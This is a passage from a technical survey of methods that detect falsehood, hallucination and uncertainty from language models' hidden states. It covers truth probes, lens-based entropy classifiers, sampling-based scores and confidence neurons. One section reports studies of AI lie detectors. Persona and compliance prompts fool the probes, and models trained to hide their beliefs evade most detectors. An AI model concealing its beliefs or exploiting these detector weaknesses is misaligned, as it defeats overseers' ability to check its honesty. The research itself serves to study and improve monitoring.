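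2. Have the model compute the perplexity of each version. Lower perplexity means that the model finds the sentence more probable.
3. Keep the fact only if the true version is among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, as a sign that the model knows it.
4. Choose a false version whose perplexity is less than 10% above that of the true one, favouring the most probable.

The false statements were often more probable than the true ones, so a probe that measured only sentence probability would do badly. On Llama 2 7B, the original probe at layer 16 averaged 74% accuracy on the new statements, compared with 83% on the original versions of the same topics. Training on the new statements raised accuracy to 77%. On OPT-6.7B, accuracy at the best layer fell from 72% to 65%. The probe detects more than plausibility, although implausible sentences had made the original task easier. Accuracy fell most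 on animals, from 79% to 58% for Llama 2, but only 116 statements about animals remained.

The results were much worse on answers the models wrote themselves. Servedio and colleagues sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and kept only questions the model answered correctly about half the time. They trained new probes on questions from all but one of the quiz websites in the dataset and tested them on the remaining site. The best average accuracy was 59%, and adjusting the cut-off didn't meaningfully improve it.

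This is far below the AUROC of up to 0.85 that Orgad and colleagues' probes achieved on TriviaQA. One likely reason is that their probes could gain from recognising hard questions, a shortcut that doesn't work when every question has about equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They also used newer models and probed them at the exact answer instead of the last token, so question difficulty may explain only part of the gap.

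### Changing the wording

A probe can fail on reworded statements because it learned the wrong direction or because the hidden states no longer separate true from false. Training a new probe on the reworded statements distinguishes these cases, because a new direction can help only if the hidden states still contain the information. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* runs this test with more than 2,000 probes on ten models.

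The researchers altered the statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, rearranging them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. They used perplexity to estimate how far each change moved the text from the model's training data. For OLMo, whose training data is public, perplexity correlated closely with how often the statements' word sequences occurred in that data.

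On the original SAPLMA statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96. The AUROCs fell as typing errors, punctuation and unusual word order raised the statements' perplexity. The decline was steeper when the researchers asked the model whether each statement was true, so the decline isn't just a weakness of the trained probes. On the exam questions in MMLU, the decline was about as steep for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form.

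Negation barely affected the retrained non-linear probe, which suggests that Levinstein and Herrmann had found a fault in their probes' training rather than missing information in the hidden states. Translation, by contrast, lowered the AUROC considerably without measurably raising perplexity, so distance from the training text, at least as measured by perplexity, can't explain every failure.

Some of the lost accuracy may have other causes. A typo in "Bhopal" can remove the name the model needs, and machine translation can introduce mistakes. Each probe also read a layer chosen using the original statements. If the model computes the truth of a French sentence at a different depth, reading that layer would make the information look weaker than it is.

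### Instructions, personas and lies

The prompt can change what a probe detects even if the statement stays the same. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two truth directions were almost at right angles, and probes trained on bare statements did much worse at some layers when the question was present. But adding the question helped probes trained on arithmetic to classify city sentences.

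In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They defined a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says in its normal role as an assistant. For each question, they collected a true answer from the assistant and a false one from the character.

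At first, each answer kept its own prompt, so a probe could succeed by noticing which prompt came with a character. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt. They then built three sets of questions that set truth against another property:

- **Likelihood:** the prompt contains wrongly answered examples and a scoring rule that rewards errors, which makes the false answer more probable.
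- **Persona belief:** the character privately believes something false, for instance that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and only the false answer has them.

The table shows the AUROC for five probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A score near 0 means the probe almost always ranks false answers above true ones.

| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
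|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Compliance explains more of the failures here than likelihood does. The probe trained on plain statements passed the likelihood test perfectly but scored far below chance on compliance. Only one of the eight existing probes scored above 0.4 on compliance, and it ranked answers the wrong way round on other tests.

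The new probe's perfect compliance score is unsurprising, because its training data included prompts that told the model to answer falsely, so the true answer broke the instruction. Its 0.98 on the character prompts is better evidence, although those prompts also call for false answers. Other confounding properties probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

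In these tests, a prompt gives the model a reason to say something false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) also tested 13 models trained to hide beliefs that the researchers could verify in the models' written reasoning. Two probes and a classifier based on token probabilities did much worse on these models than on prompted lies. A judge that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that were visible there. They conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

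### Does the model use what the probe detects?

None of these classification tests shows that the model uses the information. Suppose two entries of a hidden state are both 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but later layers use only the first. A probe on the second entry would be perfectly accurate, yet changing that entry would not affect the output.

Control tasks check for a different problem, that the probe may have memorised its training examples. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on the same hidden states but with arbitrary labels, for example by randomly assigning each city to group A or B. If the probe is 90% accurate on truth and 85% accurate on the random groups in new sentences about the same cities, it may have memorised the cities in both cases. If it were only 55% accurate on the random groups, memorisation would be a poor explanation for its accuracy on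 truth. Azaria and Mitchell's test with shuffled labels was a rough control task, but it measured only how well the probe fitted its training data. Control tasks cannot show whether a probe has learned truth or plausibility, because both follow real patterns in the text.

To test whether a model uses the direction a probe finds, researchers have to change the hidden state along that direction and see whether the output changes. When Marks and Tegmark did this on Llama 2 13B, the difference-of-means direction changed the answers far more than the logistic regression direction, although the two classified about equally well. So a probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to how much its direction affects the output.

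Interventions need controls too, since Marks and Tegmark's direction for probable text also had a large effect. A convincing test would compare shifts along the truth direction with equal-sized shifts along random directions and along a direction for probable text, and check whether unrelated answers change. If removing a direction has no effect, the model may not use it, or it may also store the same information elsewhere.

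*Truth is Universal* leaves interventions to future work, as do Liu and colleagues. Their results support the claim that hidden states contain information correlated with truth, but they don't establish that the model relies on this information when it answers.

### What a probe score supports

If a probe trained on sentences about cities gives a medical answer a score of 0.9, the score shows only that the answer's hidden state lies on the side where true city sentences usually fell. Before the score can be treated as evidence that the answer is correct, someone has to test the probe on labelled medical answers from the same model, using the same layer and a similar prompt.

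The proportion of errors also has to be similar. Suppose a probe flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. On a test set that is half wrong, 80% of the flagged answers are wrong. If the model makes only 50 mistakes in 1,000 answers, the probe flags 40 of them along with 190 correct answers, so only 17% of the flagged answers are wrong.

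## Computing uncertainty from hidden states

Some detectors estimate how likely a model's answer is to be wrong, with no claim that they have found a truth direction. They use lens readings, raw hidden states or several sampled answers to the same question. The baseline for all of them is the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, which require no extra computation. Improbable answers are wrong more often than probable ones, so reading the hidden layers is worthwhile only if it predicts errors better than these probabilities do.

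### Entropy at each layer

The simplest method applies the logit lens after every layer and computes the entropy of each resulting token distribution. This takes one run of the model and no training. In the toy model that chooses between "Paris", "Rome" and "the", the entropy falls from 1.58 bits in the early state to 1.20 in the middle and 0.44 at the end, as one would expect from a model that is settling on an answer.

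The lens wrongly decodes the rotated middle state as "Rome" with an entropy of only 0.64 bits, so low entropy in a middle layer can be an artefact of the lens.

A classifier trained on labelled answers can use entropies from hidden layers even if they don't reflect the model's uncertainty. If an entropy near 0.6 bits at layer 12 usually accompanies wrong answers, the classifier can learn that pattern. It may then detect errors well, but its accuracy wouldn't show that the entropies measure uncertainty.

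### TriLens

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier of this kind on three entropies per layer, computed by applying the lens to the residual stream, the attention sublayer's output and the feed-forward sublayer's output.

In the toy model, suppose the state starts at (0, 0), attention adds (2, 0) and the feed-forward sublayer adds (0, 2). Read separately, the attention output favours "Paris" and the feed-forward output favours "Rome", each with an entropy of 0.64 bits. Their sum, (2, 2), gives all three tokens the same logit, so the residual stream has an entropy of 1.58 bits. Its entropy would also be 1.58 bits if neither sublayer had added anything, so only the separate readings distinguish a conflict between the sublayers from a lack of information.

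A 28-layer model yields 84 numbers per answer, and a 42-layer model yields 126. Yang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using 10,000 examples from each of four question sets, half of them labelled as hallucinations. HotpotQA's questions require combining several facts, and SQuAD 2.0 asks about passages that may not contain the answer. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the three models. The ICR Probe, an earlier detector, describes each layer's update to the residual stream with one number.

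| Detector | HaluEval | SQuAD 2.0 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| SAPLMA | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ICR Probe | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| TriLens, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| TriLens, small neural network | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The gap between perplexity and TriLens overstates what the hidden layers add, because TriLens is trained on 8,000 labelled examples per dataset and perplexity uses none. The entropy of the final layer is a better baseline, since it can be computed from the model's output. On Llama 3 8B, this entropy alone scores 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.86 on HotpotQA. The logistic-regression version of TriLens scores 0.87 and 0.93, so its other inputs add about 4 and 6 points.

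On HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0, the most informative single layer can come very early, such as the second or third of 42 layers in Gemma 2 9B, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75. Lens readings at that depth are mostly noise, so these entropies probably reflect the wording of the text rather than uncertainty about the answer. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers, and SQuAD 2.0's labels mark whether the passage contains an answer, so neither dataset tests whether TriLens can catch a model's own mistakes. The paper doesn't specify who wrote the answers in the other two datasets.

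The neural network's scores are also less reliable than they appear. It averages 0.91 in the main results but only 0.87 in the paper's control experiments, with no explanation given for the difference. The logistic-regression version averages 0.88 in both.

Yang and colleagues also trained the same network on the quantity that DoLa uses, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each layer's reading and the final one. On Llama 3 8B, the network reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89 with this input, and adding the divergence to the three entropies made almost no difference. In a fairer comparison, where both signals come only from the residual stream, entropy scores higher on three datasets, but the divergence scores slightly higher on TriviaQA, at 0.87 to 0.85.

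TriLens needs a lot of arithmetic to produce its short list of numbers. The unembedding matrix of Llama 3 8B has about half a billion entries, and TriLens applies it 96 times at each token position it reads. This takes more than six times as much computation as running the model on the same token. The added computation is modest if the program reads one position per answer, but large if it reads every token of a long reply.

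### Following the chosen word through the layers

Entropy doesn't depend on which word the model picks. In an early attempt to use that information, He, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Factoscope*, gave models prompts such as "The film titled The Shining was directed by" and tried to predict whether the next word would be correct. At each layer they recorded:

- the activations of the neurons;
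- the rank of the word that the model eventually chose;
- the ten most probable tokens, and how similar in meaning they were to those of the next layer;
- the probabilities of those ten tokens.

Four small neural networks convert these records into a single vector. The program then finds the most similar vector in a reference set of labelled cases and copies its label.

On six models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, the Factoscope was 96.1% to 98.3% accurate, compared with 65.7% to 86.8% for the output probability. However, the labelling makes the task easier than it sounds, because a continuation counts as non-factual unless its first word matches the reference answer. For example, continuing a prompt about a film's director with "a man who has been in the film industry for a long time" counted as an error. The Factoscope could catch many such cases by recognising that the model was about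 to write "a" instead of a name.

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) used a similar idea with simpler tools. Their classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs from each layer's lens reading are the entropy, the rank and negative log-probability of the model's chosen token, and whether that token is among the most probable tokens that together make up 50%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the distribution. They trained and tested it on six models' answers to TriviaQA and MMLU questions. The table shows the range of AUROC across the models.

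| Input to the classifier | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, all layers | 0.75–0.85 | 0.71–0.94 |
| Tuned lens, all layers (three Llama models) | 0.78–0.85 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.62–0.77 | 0.58–0.74 |
| Model's stated confidence in its answer | 0.51–0.78 | 0.50–0.63 |

The tuned lens predicts the final output better than the logit lens, but it scored slightly lower on all three Llama models and both datasets. A classifier can learn to compensate for a lens that distorts each layer in a consistent way, so correcting the distortion adds little.

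The most useful features on TriviaQA were the entropy and log-probability at the final layer, which require only the output distribution. But a classifier using only features from the earlier layers beat one using only those from the final layer, on every model. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that intermediate layers contain information that the output probabilities lack. The comparison is imperfect, because the earlier layers supply many more features and the second-to-last layer is already close to the output.

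One of the paper's signals measures how much each feed-forward sublayer changes the lens reading, again using Jensen-Shannon divergence. Its AUROC was 0.72 to 0.77 on TriviaQA but close to chance on MMLU, where the model answers with a single letter.

### Steering towards a more confident reading

A lens score can also serve to change the answer. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, use one that they call a confidence guidance score:

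g(z) = (w · z)² / ‖z‖²

Here *z* is the hidden state after the final normalisation, and *w* is the unembedding vector of the lens's top token. The score is high when the state points in nearly the same direction as that vector. In the toy model, the score is 3.6 for the middle state and 4 for the final one. It is also 3.6 for the rotated state, where the top token is "Rome", so the score has the same weakness as the entropy.

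The researchers computed this score at each of the last three layers of three Llama and Qwen models and measured how well it predicts correct answers on four reasoning datasets. The AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 at the final layer, from 0.51 to 0.78 one layer earlier, and from 0.52 to 0.68 two layers earlier. The final layer gave the best result in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The two layers before it therefore carry some signal of correctness, but it is usually weaker than the signal in the output. The measurements don't cover the rest of the network.

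Their method, USteer, then shifts the hidden state *x* at selected layers in the direction that raises the score fastest:

x′ = x + α ∇g / ‖∇g‖

It repeats this at every token the model writes. Unlike inference-time intervention, it needs no trained truth direction, only a choice of layers and the strength α. On Llama 3.2 1B, it raised the time per token from 12.5 to 12.8 milliseconds.

With greedy decoding, USteer raised that model's accuracy by 1.6 to 4.8 points on the four datasets, and Qwen 2.5 3B's by 0.4 to 2.2 points. These differences are inconclusive by the paper's own account, since the 95% margins on the individual scores are about 2 to 7 points. Repeated sampling gives stronger evidence of a gain. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the Llama model gained 2 to 3 points at each of four temperatures, averaged over five runs. The much larger Qwen 3 32B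 never gained more than half a point, and its gain on StrategyQA was one question out of 229.

USteer's net gain on Llama 3.2 1B was 2.6 points over all questions, but 14.4 points on the 5% of answers with the lowest token probabilities. The formula explains the difference, because the shift strengthens whichever token already ranks first in the lens reading. This can decide between tokens with similar scores, but Liu, Hou and colleagues acknowledge that it may also reinforce confident mistakes. The superstition about the broken mirror would be one such mistake.

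### Predicting an error from the question alone

If a system could tell in advance which questions a model will get wrong, it could look up the answers or decline to reply. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each training question and graded them. An additional output on top of the model learned to predict the fraction of correct answers from the question, so 20 correct answers gave a target of 0.67. P(IK) worked partly on new kinds of task but was poorly calibrated on them.

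Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, applied the idea to 15 kinds of task, including translation, summarization and dialogue, from over 700 datasets. Their classifier is a small gated network like those in Llama's feed-forward sublayers. It takes as input the hidden state of Llama 2 7B at the last token of the request.

Three automatic measures label each reply by comparing it with a reference answer: word overlap, logical entailment and a question-answering test. A reply counts as faithful if it passes all three and as a hallucination if it fails all three. Replies with mixed results get neither label, which probably removes many of the hardest cases.

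The classifier was 84.3% accurate on average, with 96.0% on converting numbers between formats, 76.9% on translation and 74.2% on dialogue. The baseline used the perplexity of the request, with a cut-off fitted to the training data. The baseline was 92.1% accurate on turning data into text but only 50.4% on translation. Asking the model whether it could answer accurately was of little use, because its answer was nearly always yes.

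The paper also tested whether the hidden states of another model, Mistral 7B, could predict Llama 2's hallucinations. They were only slightly less accurate than Llama 2's own, at 81.0% compared with 82.6% on question answering, and the gap was no more than 4 points on three other tasks. Most of what the classifier detects is therefore not specific to Llama 2, perhaps because some requests are hard for any model of this size. That would be useful to know, but it is only weak evidence about the state of one particular model.

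Ji and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell whether Llama 2 had seen a piece of news during training. The seen group was BBC headlines from 2020, and the unseen group was headlines from 2024, after the model's release. The classifier reached an accuracy of 80.2% and an F1 score of 80.3%, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The researchers matched the two groups for length and general meaning, but headlines from different years still mention different people and events, so a classifier could learn to date them without detecting whether the model had read them. Repeating the test on a model trained after 2024 would help to settle this, because a classifier that still separated the two groups would be detecting the date.

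The main advantage of predicting errors from the question alone is speed. Reading the hidden state took 0.05 seconds per request, while generating a reply of up to 50 tokens took 3.37 seconds. But the method gives every answer to a question the same score, so it cannot pick out the correct one among several.

### Using every layer at once

A probe on one layer may miss information in another. *InternalInspector I²* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the hidden state, attention output and feed-forward output of every layer at the last token. For Llama 2 7B, this gives 32 × 4,096 × 3, or about 393,000, numbers per answer, compared with 96 for TriLens on a model of the same depth. A convolutional network or a small transformer compresses the 393,000 numbers into a short vector. Training pulls the vectors of correct answers together and pushes them away from those of incorrect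 ones, while a classifier learns to turn each vector into a confidence score.

Beigi and colleagues support this design with an inequality about information:

I(C; Θ | X, Y) ≥ Δ − ε

*X* is the question, *Y* is the reply, *C* is whether the reply is correct, and Θ is the internal states. The left side is the information that the internal states add about correctness once the question and the reply are known. Δ is how much more information the internal states contain about the right answer than the reply does. ε is the uncertainty about the right answer that remains once the reply and its correctness are known.

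The inequality holds, but it can't justify the method. A model with fixed weights computes its hidden states deterministically from the text, so anyone with the question, the reply and unlimited computing power could work them out. In this formal sense they add no information, so the left side is zero and Δ can never be larger than ε. Hidden states are useful in practice because the model has already done most of the interpretation of the text, and a small classifier can build on the result.

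The paper measures accuracy and calibration, the latter using the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by confidence score and averages the gap between the score and the fraction correct. On TriviaQA, the log-probability of the answer had an ECE of 0.20 and classified 45% of answers correctly, while SAPLMA had an ECE of 0.16 and classified 60% correctly. Beigi and colleagues report that InternalInspector improves accuracy by up to 20.4% and ECE by up to 8.9% across six question sets.

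The accuracy comparison favors trained methods because it classifies an answer as correct if its score is above a fixed cut-off. Always choosing the more common label would be right at least half the time, so an accuracy of 45% suggests a badly placed cut-off. The log-probability might still rank the answers reasonably well, which AUROC would measure.

### Comparing several sampled answers

The spread of a model's answers is another sign of uncertainty, but counting different wordings as different answers exaggerates the uncertainty. Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital ten times. Four replies are "Canberra", two are "It's Canberra", one is "The capital is Canberra" and three are "Sydney". The entropy over these four strings is 1.85 bits, although they express only two answers.

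Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), corrects for this in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each one entails the other, as judged by a language model.
3. Compute the entropy over the clusters, using each cluster's share of the samples or of their total probability.

In the example, the clusters have shares of 70% and 30%, which gives 0.88 bits. The method doesn't read hidden states and needs no labelled answers, but it is slow because ten samples take ten times as much generation as one, plus up to 90 entailment checks. It also did worse than the linear probe that Obeso and colleagues trained to detect invented details in long answers.

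EigenScore replaces the entailment checks with a calculation on hidden states. It comes from *INSIDE* (2024), by Chen, Liu and colleagues, a different team from the one behind Activation Decoding. The program samples K answers and saves a middle-layer hidden state at the last token of each one. It then builds a K × K matrix Σ, whose entries are the covariances between the answers' hidden states, and computes:

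EigenScore = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI)

The determinant grows as the hidden states spread across more directions. If the states of two answers each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, the determinant is 1 − 0.99² = 0.02, and the score is −1.96. If the correlation is 0.5, the determinant is 0.75 and the score is −0.14, which indicates more disagreement between the answers. The small constant α keeps the determinant above zero when two answers have identical states.

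Both scores are low when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Chen and colleagues try to reduce such cases by clipping extreme activations while the model writes, which makes it less overconfident. The samples must come from the model under test, so neither score works for a single answer that someone else wrote.

Once trained, a semantic entropy probe needs only one run of the model per question, instead of repeated sampling. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) computed semantic entropy for a set of training questions, divided the results into high and low, and trained a logistic regression to predict the group from one hidden state. Training requires many sampled answers, but nobody has to mark them as right or wrong.

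Yang and colleagues included these probes in their comparison. The probes' average AUROC over the three models was 0.68 on both HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0, 0.64 on HotpotQA and 0.74 on TriviaQA. That is 11 or 12 points above perplexity on the first two datasets, 2 points above it on TriviaQA and 2 points below it on HotpotQA. The test doesn't suit the method, because semantic entropy describes how much a model's own answers to a question vary, and a high value doesn't imply that an answer supplied by someone else is false.

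### Results on new datasets

Perplexity and semantic entropy are not trained on labelled answers, so only their cut-offs need adjusting for new data. Trained detectors can lose much more accuracy when the data changes. The Factoscope was trained on relations such as those between films and their directors. He et al. also tested it on three relations left out of training: books and their authors, celebrities and their countries, and athletes and their countries. The last column shows the average of those three tests.

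| Model | Output probability, all relations | Factoscope, familiar relations | Factoscope, new relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 86.8% | 96.1% | 85.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 71.5% | 96.7% | 88.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 72.5% | 98.2% | 84.4% |
| StableLM 7B | 86.4% | 98.3% | 67.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 65.7% | 98.3% | 87.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 70.9% | 97.4% | 87.2% |

The comparison with output probability is rough because the columns cover different questions, but it suggests that the Factoscope keeps a clear lead on the Llama and Vicuna models, has none on GPT-2 XL, and falls behind on StableLM. The features that track words through the layers helped more on new relations than on familiar ones. One likely reason is that they don't depend on the subject, whereas different neurons respond to books and to athletes.

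When Yang and colleagues trained TriLens on one of their four datasets and tested it on another, its average AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.91 on the training dataset. This drop was smaller than those of the ICR Probe, which fell from 0.83 to 0.74, and SAPLMA, which fell from 0.78 to 0.68. Perplexity, which needs no training, averages 0.63 on the same datasets. TriLens therefore keeps most of its advantage over perplexity on a new dataset, at least when both datasets contain short English questions and went through the same software. This result could also come from a shared pattern in how the datasets' false answers differ from the true ones. A test on each model's own free-form answers could rule that out.

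The classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on requests worked on new tasks of the same type but not reliably on other types. After training on question answering, it was 73% accurate on new question-answering tasks and 65% accurate on translation, where using the request's perplexity gave only 50% accuracy. After training on translation, it was 74% accurate on new translation tasks but 38% accurate on question answering, which is worse than giving every request the same label.

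The training target may also matter. Kossen and colleagues found that probes trained to predict semantic entropy generalized better to new datasets than probes trained to predict correctness. Correctness depends on the facts each dataset asks about, whereas a model's tendency to vary its answers may be more similar across subjects.

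## What kind of uncertainty these signals track

A model can be wrong without being uncertain, so a score that predicts errors doesn't necessarily measure uncertainty. Much of a model's final confidence forms in its last few layers, which makes readings from earlier layers hard to interpret.

### Neurons that change confidence but not the answer

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied a group of neurons in the last feed-forward sublayer that they call entropy neurons. Each feed-forward neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. For entropy neurons this vector is unusually long, but it points in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions among the 768 dimensions of its hidden state.

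The neurons act through the final normalisation, as the outlier entry did when it distorted the toy model's lens reading. Adding a long vector in an ignored direction brings the logits closer together, which flattens the distribution without changing the ranking of the tokens.

For example, if a neuron raises the toy model's unused third entry from 0 to 3, the probability of "Paris" drops from 69% to 51% and the entropy rises from 1.14 to 1.47 bits. "Paris" still ranks first, "the" second and "Rome" third.

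To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at its average and measured how much the quality of GPT-2 Small's predictions changed. They then repeated the measurement with the normalisation scale held constant. This made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made the effect much smaller for six entropy neurons and removed most of it for some of those six. The researchers also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

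One of these neurons keeps the model's entropy higher when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues fed 100-token passages to GPT-2 Small twice in a row. On the second pass, the model could copy what came next, so its entropy fell sharply. Holding the neuron at its average level from the first pass made the entropy up to 70% lower still. On ordinary text, the same neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Part of the final entropy can therefore come from a general adjustment that limits confident errors, rather than from uncertainty about a particular fact.

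### What a middle-layer entropy says about the final confidence

Entropy measured at layer 20 of a 32-layer model leaves out any adjustment the last layer makes. So the model's final confidence can differ between two texts with the same entropy at layer 20, even if the logit lens already shows the right token for both.

In middle layers, the top token's probability may not refer to an answer. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) uses the logit lens to follow the calibration of models that classify news as real or fake by choosing A or B. It measures confidence both as the probability of the top token in the whole vocabulary, following Joshi and colleagues (2025), and as the share of probability on A or B alone. The two measures agree on all the large effects. In the middle layers, however, the top token is often an ordinary word. A 60% probability on "the"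 doesn't measure confidence that a story is fake, so a calibration curve for those layers has no clear meaning.

The confidence a model states in words is another quantity, which *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) treats separately from accuracy. One of its methods trains linear probes to predict how often the model answers a question correctly over 50 samples, and another shifts the model's hidden states to change its stated confidence.

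Middle-layer entropy may therefore help rank answers by their risk of error, but it doesn't predict the model's final probability for its answer or the confidence stated in its output.

### Ignorance and open-endedness

Entropy alone can't show whether the model lacks a fact or the text is open-ended. Semantic entropy helps when the alternatives are only different wordings of one answer, but it would still be high if a user asked for any city in France, because many different answers are correct.

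A larger model can help separate the two cases. Suppose a small model spreads its probability over several decades for a mayor's year of birth, and a larger model puts 90% on one year. The small model was probably uncertain because it hadn't learned a fact that the larger model had. If both models spread their probability after "My favourite colour is", the text is probably open-ended. The comparison fails if neither model has learned the fact, or if the larger one has learned a wrong answer and gives it high probability.

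In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) try to identify the source of uncertainty from the hidden states. They distinguish ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each kind, they start from published lists of words that express doubt, such as "unclear" or "contradictory", and words that express certainty, such as "unquestionably". They use the averaged Jacobian behind the J-lens to turn each word into a direction in the hidden state. They then subtract the average certainty direction from the average doubt direction to get one axis per kind, and make the four axes perpendicular to each other. The method doesn't need answers labelled right or wrong.

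To check whether models make similar distinctions, the researchers wrote 12 pairs of prompts for each kind of uncertainty. In one pair, the first prompt describes a morning van and an evening van and asks how many crates "it" carried, and the second names the van. For each kind, they averaged the hidden-state differences between paired prompts in Qwen3.5 27B and decoded each average with the J-lens. Unclear references gave words such as "ambiguous", missing figures gave "cannot" and "inability", and conflicting records gave "controversial". Implausible claims, such as a kitten that weighs 9 kilograms, gave "dubious". The directions for the first three kinds had cosine similarities of 0.51 to 0.65, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The model therefore distinguishes these kinds of uncertainty, but their directions overlap considerably.

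The four kinds don't correspond to epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Braun and colleagues count both information missing from the question and knowledge missing from the model as incompleteness. Only the missing knowledge is epistemic, because further training would supply a birth year the model never learned but not a handling charge that a question about a shipment omits.

They also combine the four axes into a single score for models that reason before answering. At the marker that ends the reasoning, the score measures how closely the part of the hidden state that lies in the four-axis space points towards doubt. The size of that part doesn't affect the score, so a weak signal of doubt can score as high as a strong one. The researchers multiply this score by the average entropy of the reasoning tokens and call the result the U-Lens.

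They tested it on Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small, with 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. Wrong answers tend to be longer, so a score can predict errors just by tracking length. The last column therefore compares only outputs of similar length. The AUROCs are averages over the three models.

| Score | AUROC | AUROC at similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Output length | 0.69 | 0.52 |
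| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Average token entropy | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Hidden-state score alone | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| U-Lens | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Averaging the Jacobian over many texts preserves some information about uncertainty. At similar lengths, the U-Lens beats token entropy by about 3 points on average and scores highest on all three models. But without the length control, it scores 0.66 on Magistral, slightly below the 0.68 for length alone.

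These figures show that the score predicts wrong answers, but not whether it identifies the right kind of uncertainty, because the benchmarks have no labels for that. Adding one of the four directions to the hidden states can make a model's answers hesitant even on simple questions, so the directions affect what it writes. Braun and colleagues caution that the readout is not a calibrated safety detector.

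### Confident errors after post-training

Entropy and repeated sampling give little sign of an error when a model assigns high probability to a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues argue that post-training, in which developers train a model to follow instructions and give preferred replies, makes such errors much more common. They call this the alignment paradox.

The paper compared five base models, trained only to predict text, with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. PopQA has many questions about obscure subjects. An answer's confidence was the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and answers at 95% or above counted as confident. The third column below is calculated from the paper's counts.

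| Model | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that are wrong | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.10 → 0.38 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.04 → 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.02 → 0.26 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.02 → 0.26 |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.07 → 0.37 |

The instruction-tuned models also gave many more confident correct answers, so part of the increase in confident errors comes from the models being confident more often. The third column accounts for this and still shows a large change. When the base models were at least 95% confident, that confidence was roughly accurate. At the same confidence level, the tuned versions of Mistral 7B and the two Qwen models were wrong about a quarter of the time.

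The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's breakdown by dataset doesn't match its main results. For Qwen3 8B, the breakdown shows confident errors increasing tenfold, from 92 to 924, rather than 35-fold as in the main results. The breakdown also shows accuracy rising after post-training, whereas the main results show it falling. Both sets of results show confident errors increasing at least tenfold for every model listed.

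Some of the increase comes from the chat format. Huang and colleagues gave three instruction-tuned models a bare question without the usual chat markers, and the number of confident errors fell:

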